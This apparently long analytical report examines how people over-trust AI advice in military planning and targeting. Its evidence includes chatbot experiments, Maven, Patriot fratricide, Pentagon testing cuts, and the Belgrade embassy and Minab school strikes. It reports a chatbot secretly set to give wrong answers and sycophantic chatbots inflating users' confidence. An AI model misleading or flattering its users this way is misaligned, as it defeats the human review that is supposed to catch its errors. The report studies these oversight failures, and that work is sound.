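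Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people's reliance on a language model in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One such puzzle might ask how long 100 trucks need to move 100 loads if five trucks move five loads in five hours. Many people say 100 hours, but the answer is five. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short justification in both cases.

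Participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. In the third experiment, some participants earned a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Experiment | Right answers without AI | Right answers when the AI was correct | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers rejected by those who asked |
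|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

People did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. But the chatbot was wrong only about half the time, and in the first experiment participants with access to it still got about 51 per cent of the answers right, compared with 46 per cent without it. If people relied on it equally whatever its accuracy, it would improve their results as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. A headquarters could therefore find that a tool improves its plans on average, even though its staff approve some errors they would have avoided without it.

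The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without it, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A commander who asks reviewers how sure they are may therefore learn little about whether the tool has misled them.

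People with a chatbot may also stop admitting that they do not know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment with Step 3.5 Flash, a model that usually got the questions wrong. Without AI, participants admitted ignorance 44 per cent of the time and answered correctly 27 per cent of the time. With AI, they admitted ignorance 3 per cent of the time and answered correctly 9 per cent of the time. Paying them for accuracy raised these figures only to 8 and 16 per cent.

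### Why reviewers accept errors

One reason people accept wrong AI advice is that a long run of correct outputs has built their trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

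All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much that run contributed. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, has more direct evidence. It found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore check better tools less carefully. The best tool in DASH-3 produced viable plans 97 per cent of the time. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 32 viable plans, on average, between failures.

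Fluent wording may also make a wrong answer seem accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. Shaw and Nave also suspect that the chatbot's fluent, confident style had this effect, but they did not vary it. A direct test would give some people a wrong answer in polished prose and others the same answer in clumsy prose. A chatbot that agrees with its users can also make a wrong answer seem accurate. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. An officer who asks whether Mill Bridge is a good crossing may therefore get a list of reasons why it is.

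Staff who use a tool for months may also lose the habit or skill of checking independently. An hour-long experiment cannot measure this. Shaw and Nave point to research on endoscopy, in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI did worse when they later worked without it. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors such effects among its own users. A staff could monitor them by planning an occasional exercise without the tool and comparing the results over time.

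The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). But among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that in earlier experiments time pressure increased reliance on automation in some cases and reduced it in others. In a headquarters, reviewers also have to spend time on false alarms, such as the dozens of flags that a hallucination detector can raise on one plan.

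### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but loses the benefit of the tool. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

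In the experiment, cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These rates are probably much too high, because they count everyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed.

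Medicine provides better evidence of underuse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. The doctors in the first study may have ignored good suggestions or not known how to ask for them.

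Officers report conditional rather than blind trust in AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are mostly senior officers. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and remained under some human control. The survey did not test whether they would notice an error.

### Results of the proposed remedies

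Telling people how reliable a tool is changes how they use it, but does not necessarily help them spot errors. In both aircraft experiments, participants read either that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, while the label made almost no difference to the comparable civilians. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. A label helps only if it is true under the conditions in which the tool is used, and these can change overnight, for example in a flood.

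Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and they rarely switched to wrong advice, whereas people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot usually followed its errors. This comparison only weakly supports the proposal, because the tasks and the advice differed, the chatbot's users had chosen to ask for help, and neither team randomized whether people decided before or after seeing the advice. Deciding first also uses some of the time the tool saves, so a staff could apply the rule only to critical facts. For example, an officer could list the crossings believed to be open before reading the tool's plan.

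Explanations of AI advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit. Additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit.

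Warnings and alternatives may help a little. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales staff an AI's analyses of marketing data, repeatedly warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find some. Dividing the analysis into clear steps and listing alternatives for each decision had a positive effect, but participants often struggled to reason through them.

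Military planners have used AI-generated alternatives on a larger scale. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how his planning team at U.S. Forces Japan had language models produce several descriptions of the command's purpose. Each was coherent but failed at a different point, usually by putting one of the command's roles above the others. The planners concluded that no single description was adequate and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. This is a first-hand account without measurements, and it concerns priorities more than facts. Plans that draw on the same database may differ in many ways and still share its errors, such as a route over the demolished Mill Bridge.

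The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts, who became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after training. That skill is different from noticing that a convincing plan depends on a false record. If knowledge of AI changes how much people rely on it, a short introductory course could also move beginners towards the peak of overconfidence on Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

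Payment and feedback had the clearest measured effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, together they more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers. The researchers always combined the two, so their separate effects are unknown. Even with both, people whose chatbot was wrong did much worse than people without a chatbot.

Feedback in a headquarters is slower and often incomplete, because staff may never learn which of their approvals were mistaken. Incident reporting could supply some of the missing feedback. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units document the tool's flaws and users' mistakes and make an officer responsible for this, but it gives no measured results. Such reports cover only the errors that someone has discovered, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

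### From volunteers to a headquarters at war

Paid online workers may be worse than professionals at checking AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four used experts on tasks suited to their work. Several of the nine used workers on Amazon's online marketplace, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a realistic task.

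Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were doing a task from their own profession, and even the most experienced lost much of their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated diagnosis experiment, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

A wartime staff differs from these groups in ways that could increase or reduce the bias. Officers know that lives depend on the plan, and their colleagues may question it. But officers may also be exhausted, and they could become less watchful because their tools will probably be right far more often than Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation can also cause overreliance, even without individual bias, by ordering its staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy justifies. The percentages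 from these experiments are therefore not estimates of how many errors a military staff would miss. The finding that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice is more likely to apply to military staffs, because the experiments found it in both volunteers and health professionals.

### Reviewers with information of their own

Human review is more likely to work when the reviewer can check the advice against something other than the tool. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, and most did not change their answers to match wrong advice. When Horowitz and Kahn hid one of the identifying features completely, people switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. In the medical research, people also deferred more to advice that was harder to verify. Expertise also gives a reviewer something to compare the advice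 with, which may be why the most experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions.

An officer who has read last night's patrol report can see in seconds that a plan relies on a demolished bridge, Mill Bridge, even if the plan is well written. But if the officer has read only the tool's summary of that report, and the summary leaves out the demolition, reading it will not help them catch the error.

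Additional reviewers help for the same reason and have the same limit. If each of three officers misses 80 per cent of errors, roughly as the chatbot's users did, and they miss them independently, about half of the errors will get past all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). But if all three check the plan against the same out-of-date entry, they will all approve the bridge. A headquarters would gain more by giving one of them the patrol reports than by adding a fourth reviewer.

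## Systems in service: field reports and official tests

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations, now use the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Many of the people who check AI advice in wartime therefore do so on Maven. Project Maven began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for possible targets. Early users viewed its detections in the programs they already used to watch the video, according to the national security website Lawfare. The data company Palantir helped build a separate display for the detections, which became the Maven Smart System.

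### What each part of Maven does

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on unpublished Palantir documents, official demonstrations and a book about Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Maven's image-recognition software searches satellite pictures and drone video and marks each possible target with a yellow box. A person can then confirm or reject the label.

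Fusion software puts these detections on one map with other information, such as radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Outdated records can enter at this stage. One such record was behind the strike on a school at Minab, though Maven's part in that strike is unclear. When a user selects a target, another program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

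Palantir later added language models through AIP, the platform that Schroder and colleagues adapted for their battalion planner. Staff can use the models to ask questions in plain language, analyse documents and develop courses of action. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that the models can also find patterns in thousands of detections.

Published accounts disagree about how much Anthropic's Claude, the language model Maven used until 2026, did in targeting. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If so, a hallucination could have put a false reason into the legal case for a strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes Claude as a late addition that coordinated other parts of the system and did not recommend targets directly, but calls its own picture of Maven somewhat speculative. If that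 picture is right, most errors in target lists would have come from other parts of the system.

The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Another model will make different mistakes, so evidence about Maven with Claude may not apply once Claude is replaced.

Language models have also increased the amount of material to check. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without them and 5,000 with them, according to Manson's interview with GZERO Media (2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Suppose 20 people work in two 12-hour shifts and share the checking equally. Each person would have about 14 minutes per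 target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than three at 5,000.

### Maven's published recognition rates

Maven once identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as poor weather or low visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, and quotes no response to them from the Pentagon or Palantir. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, so its current accuracy could be much higher, but CSIS gives no newer recognition rate.

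The published figures also leave out details that a planner would need. They don't separate missing a missile launcher from labelling a bus as a launcher, though the second mistake could lead to a strike on the bus. They also don't show how well people did in bad weather. Fog makes a picture unlike the training data, but it also hides objects, so part of the fall in accuracy might have happened with any observer.

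Terrain has had a similar effect. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. These are covariate shifts, because the images changed but the correct labels for the people and tanks did not. Training a single model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review, so developers cannot quickly adapt one to a new country.

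An enemy can cause such a shift deliberately. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it comes from daily use at the front. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

### The recogniser that was confidently wrong

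In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a similar failure in an experimental target recogniser. The program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data taken from an oblique angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, taken from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data.

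This was another covariate shift, in which the missiles were the same but the viewing angle had changed. Their number had also changed, so the test does not show how much of the fall came from the angle alone. Simpson did not name the program or say how many images the testers used, and the percentages are approximate.

The confidence figure stayed high when accuracy fell, so it could not have alerted an operator to the problem, but a record of the sensor's angle could have. If every training image was taken from an oblique angle, a simple rule could flag any overhead image without an out-of-distribution score.

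A small test on labelled images would also have revealed the problem. Suppose an analyst checks the program's answers on ten images from the new sensor. A recogniser that is right 90 per cent of the time will get five or fewer right in only about one in 600 such tests, while one that is right 25 per cent of the time will do so in about 98 per cent of them. Ten images are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but enough to reveal a gap this large. The images should show different scenes, because the program could misidentify ten pictures of the same launcher for the same reason.

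The remedy is to train on images from more angles, which is hard to do with an enemy's weapons. Developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from any angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly generate artificial images to make up for the shortage. Simpson still wanted the Air Force to keep working on automatic recognition.

### Patriot in 2003

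Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. It is a weapon rather than a planning tool, and its classification software applied fixed criteria instead of learning from examples. But official inquiries examined the errors in unusual detail and distinguished the software's mistakes from the procedures that led crews to act on them.

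The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Patriot later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a crew shot that down too.

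The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. It lists the classification criteria, the crew's training and several other conditions as separate contributory factors.

| Part of the system | What the inquiry found | What could have reduced the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent | Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have |
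| Crew procedure | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms | Practice with false alarms, and a delay before firing |
| Identification signals | The Tornado's equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for another signal | A check of every aircraft's signal after take-off, and a full set of codes |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States | A direct link to a wider picture of the airspace |

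Narrower criteria might have kept the software from classifying the Tornado as a missile. Even after this error, a procedure that made the crew wait before firing might have saved the aircraft, because investigators thought the classification would probably have changed as the flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days of the campaign, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Statisticians call such a change in how common each class is a label shift. Even if the software's error rate for each aircraft stays the same, false alarms make up a larger share of its warnings when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft,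 which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements.

An exercise with thousands of friendly flights and a few missiles would have tested the procedure well. Testers could also have checked the classification rules before the war by running the published approach routes to coalition air bases through the software. The second test might have revealed the problem, because the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights when Patriot classified it as a missile.

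In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) reports that a series of earlier operational tests had found misclassifications of this kind. Developers did not fully correct them in later software, and crew training did not cover them. The Defense Science Board also noted that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

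Crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch such errors. Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their aircraft-tracking skills had atrophied, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and, according to Hawley, training with confusing situations and surprises.

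### Official tests of language models

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's AI office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a crowdsourced test of language models for military medicine. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered for red teaming, a deliberate search for faults, on three popular models. The organisers hid the models' names from them. Using fictional patients, the volunteers asked the models to summarise clinical notes or give medical advice.

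The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics. The Pentagon did not say how many of these were hallucinations. It also did not publish the number of exchanges, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the total. Such a rate would not describe ordinary use anyway, because the participants were trying to make the models fail.

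The test is relevant to planning because a model can omit a demolished bridge from a patrol report much as it can omit a drug allergy from a clinical note. It also shows how an armed force could collect examples from people who know the subject. The organisers planned to turn the results into standard test sets for future products. A headquarters could do the same with fictional patrol reports and publish the number of attempts as well as the number of faults.

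Official guidance from the same period is mostly about organisation. The AI office said it was writing a playbook to help other parts of the Pentagon run similar tests. The military health system issued AI planning guidance with seven priorities for a new policy council, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). CSET's advice on decision-support systems is more specific. It recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what conditions staff may use a tool, that operators involved in lethal missions pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly. A rule about conditions could have helped with the 2021 recogniser, for example by limiting it to oblique views until someone had tested it from overhead.

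The Pentagon's use of AI has grown much faster than the published evidence about its accuracy. Around the time of the DASH-2 trial, The War Zone reported an official's estimate that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million people used AI in their work. More than 1.7 million have since opened GenAI.mil, though not all of them necessarily use it for work. Defense One reports that the platform now offers tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but gives no accuracy figures for them. With this many users, even a low error rate can produce many errors. If a million people each asked one question a week and 1 per cent of the answers contained a false statement that nobody noticed, 10,000 false statements would enter their work each week.

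None of these accounts gives or cites a hallucination rate for a planning tool in service. CSIS describes Maven's language tools in detail but does not say how often they invent something, and the published results of the medical test concern other uses. Ohlund reports that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but that was an experiment with a prepared briefing. The rate in service may still be low, and someone may have measured it in secret. An armed force could measure it by taking a random sample of statements from plans in real use and having specialists count those that the tool's records do not support.

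### The test office and its auditors

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees tests of weapons and other systems in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had duties the law did not require, and that these hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems.

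A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. DOT&E had also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, for several reasons.

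GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes and others outside the main category of large acquisitions, and whether DOT&E needs more secure workspace for classified work. These questions matter for planning tools because Maven runs on classified networks. Testing a language model also requires different skills from testing a missile, and DOT&E has called for investment in recruiting and training specialists in AI, software and data analysis.

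### Fielding fast and correcting in use

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that delay is itself dangerous. "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," he told a conference in September 2026. By his account, commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Getting a new product from a call for proposals to permission to run on military networks can take 18 months, and his office is trying to shorten this. (The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to a press release republished by Soldier Systems (2026).)

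Use in the field can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. Developers who trained a recogniser on intact tanks might not think to test it on tanks without turrets. If they receive such cases quickly, they can fix the tool for all its users. In one case from DASH-2, a single fix would have removed most of the invalid recommendations.

But this method works only if someone notices the errors and reports them. Forecast International warns that fast deployment could overwhelm the Pentagon's ability to validate its data, and Manson told GZERO Media that the chance to cross-check targets is quietly eroding. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that human approval of targets could become a formality. These are informed judgements rather than measurements of how many errors reviewers miss. Patriot's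 history gives firmer evidence that finding a fault is not enough. Testers had found one, but the crews still trained without knowing about it.

Mistaken strikes are especially hard to learn from because damage to a building does not show whether the building was the right target, so someone has to investigate afterwards. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 per cent and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. If so, the Pentagon has lost many of the people who could have told developers which targets were wrong.

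Correcting a tool while it is in use makes the most sense when its mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. If a tool writes a supply summary with a wrong total, a clerk can compare it with the stock list and report the error the same day. But if it recommends the wrong building for a strike, the correction may come after people have died. An armed force could therefore release a language model for summaries now and wait to use it for target lists until it has passed further tests.

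Testing can also begin before a product is finished. In separate recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, GAO called for testers to help plan purchases from the start, for repeated tests during development and for continuing advice from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

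## Case reports: strikes planned on wrong data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. A US military database still listed the site as a naval facility. Much of the argument since then has been about the AI tools that helped prepare the target list. But American forces also hit the wrong building because of bad data in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without such tools. Comparing the two cases helps separate what AI contributed at Minab from what can go wrong without it.

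### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In spring 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in response to its government's repression in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The planners had believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that bought military equipment. The real headquarters stood about 300 metres away.

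Two official accounts explain the mistake. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the testimony that George Tenet, then the agency's director, gave to Congress. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, sets out the explanation he gave in Beijing as President Clinton's envoy. The target was the only one the CIA picked in the whole campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), and Tenet said the agency had no written procedure for choosing targets.

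The CIA had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. Officers consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None showed the directorate, so an intelligence officer in Washington estimated its position. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east, two hotels and a political party's headquarters, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, assuming that a given house number would lie level with the same number on the next street. Soldiers use similar methods to find a rough position in the field. Such methods work for addresses only if parallel streets share the same numbering, in the same direction and with odd numbers on the same side. Some of these conditions did not hold in New Belgrade, and the estimated position was that of the embassy.

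From then on, everyone treated the estimate as a fact. CIA officials reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody presented or questioned the method used to estimate the location. The documents sent to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. Tenet concluded that a nomination should state how certain the location is and what evidence supports it. The order template that Park and colleagues published in 2026 still has no heading for either. Pickering adds that everyone trusted the procedure because earlier locations had so often proved correct. A run of good results can also make people less careful with AI advice.

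### Why the databases did not catch the error

European Command checked the target by comparing the coordinates on its data sheet with those in a database. An analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the target's information in that database, so the coordinates matched. Tenet called this process circular. The comparison could reveal a typing mistake, but not that the coordinates belonged to a different building.

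Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals and schools near the coordinates and found none. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that included it still gave its old site, about four miles away. The "no-hit list" of buildings that pilots must not bomb had the same error because, Pickering explained, it and the target database were not constructed independently. Satellite pictures didn't help either, because analysts could see no flag or seal on the building.

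The correct address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American diplomats had visited the new building. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but only in passing, and nobody copied it into these databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so places to avoid received little attention, and that maintenance was often the first thing cut when resources were short. Nobody was looking for an embassy, so nobody asked the CIA employees who knew where it was.

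One intelligence officer suspected an error. He had learned of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples about the discrepancy, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He could not pass it on before he left for two days of training. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he found the building on that night's target list. He called Naples again and learned that the bomber was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but the people in Europe later said they had understood that it was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate, and no one senior enough to stop the strike heard about his doubts.

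China did not accept this account. Its foreign minister told Pickering that the Chinese government and people could not believe the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's record of the visit summarises Pickering's explanation much as he gave it, so the two governments disagreed only about whether it was true. Tenet's testimony does little to confirm the explanation, because both drew on the same internal investigation and use many of the same phrases. Still, Tenet publicly admitted that his agency had used an unsuitable method, had no procedure and had neglected its databases, which is more embarrassing than a cover story would need to be.

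Deputy Defence Secretary Hamre also told the same hearing that targeting procedures would change (Hamre, 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). The government set up faster updates for critical database entries and told its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The embassy rule would have helped in Belgrade, but it does not cover a building that becomes a school.

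### Checks that share a source

The reviews in the Belgrade case offered much less protection than their number suggests. Suppose a staff has three checks, each of which misses 10 per cent of wrong targets. If the checks are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of wrong targets get past all three. Now suppose that all three rely on the same database, and that false entries in it make 10 per cent of wrong targets look right. Each check still misses 10 per cent, but all three miss the same targets, so 10 per cent get through, a hundred times as many as with independent checks.

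Most real checks fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of wrong targets that the shared record makes look right, and m the chance that a reviewer misses one of the others through a separate lapse. Then

missed by one check = s + (1 − s) × m

missed by all three checks = s + (1 − s) × m³

In each row of the table, a single check misses 10 per cent of wrong targets.

| Hidden by the shared record (s) | Separate lapses (m) | Missed by one check | Missed by all three |
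|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If the shared record hides 10 per cent and reviewers also make mistakes, the combined figure is slightly above 10 per cent.

A fourth check against the same record would hardly change the result. In the row where s is 5 per cent, it would lower the share of missed targets from 5.01 to 5.00 per cent. A fourth check that also missed 10 per cent but used a separate source, such as a new photograph or a call to someone who knows the city, would lower that share to 0.5 per cent.

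These rates are invented, because no armed force has published the miss rates of its target reviews. But the formulas show why testing each check separately is not enough. Each check by itself catches 90 per cent of wrong targets in every row of the table, so such a test would give the same result for every row. To estimate s, testers would have to plant false entries in a copy of the database and count how many pass all the checks.

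For some targets, s is close to 100 per cent because the false record led someone to nominate them. Any later comparison with that record will confirm the nomination, which was the danger at Minab.

### The school in Minab

A Bloomberg News investigation in September 2026 gives the most detailed public account of the strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports its findings at length. The findings rest on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. More than two dozen other people described procedures or gave background.

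By this account, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds as part of a larger attack. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Casualty figures differ. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name and rebuilt their family trees. It recorded at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). They later reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Airwars and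 Bloomberg both give minimums, so their figures don't rule out the higher Iranian ones.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. NPR (2026) reports that it was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, while Bloomberg, using satellite pictures, dates the finished walls and new entrances to 2017 or earlier. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and a local business listing. But it was still close to the base, and some of its pupils were children of Guard officers who worked there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A record that covers a whole compound can therefore become wrong about one building while remaining right about most of the others.

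In February 2026, the military's main intelligence database still classified the site as a Guard facility. The entry was an erroneous data point, like the one for Mill Bridge. It had the usual format and had once been true, so a score that measures how unusual a record is would have given no grounds to flag it.

### Four chances to correct the record

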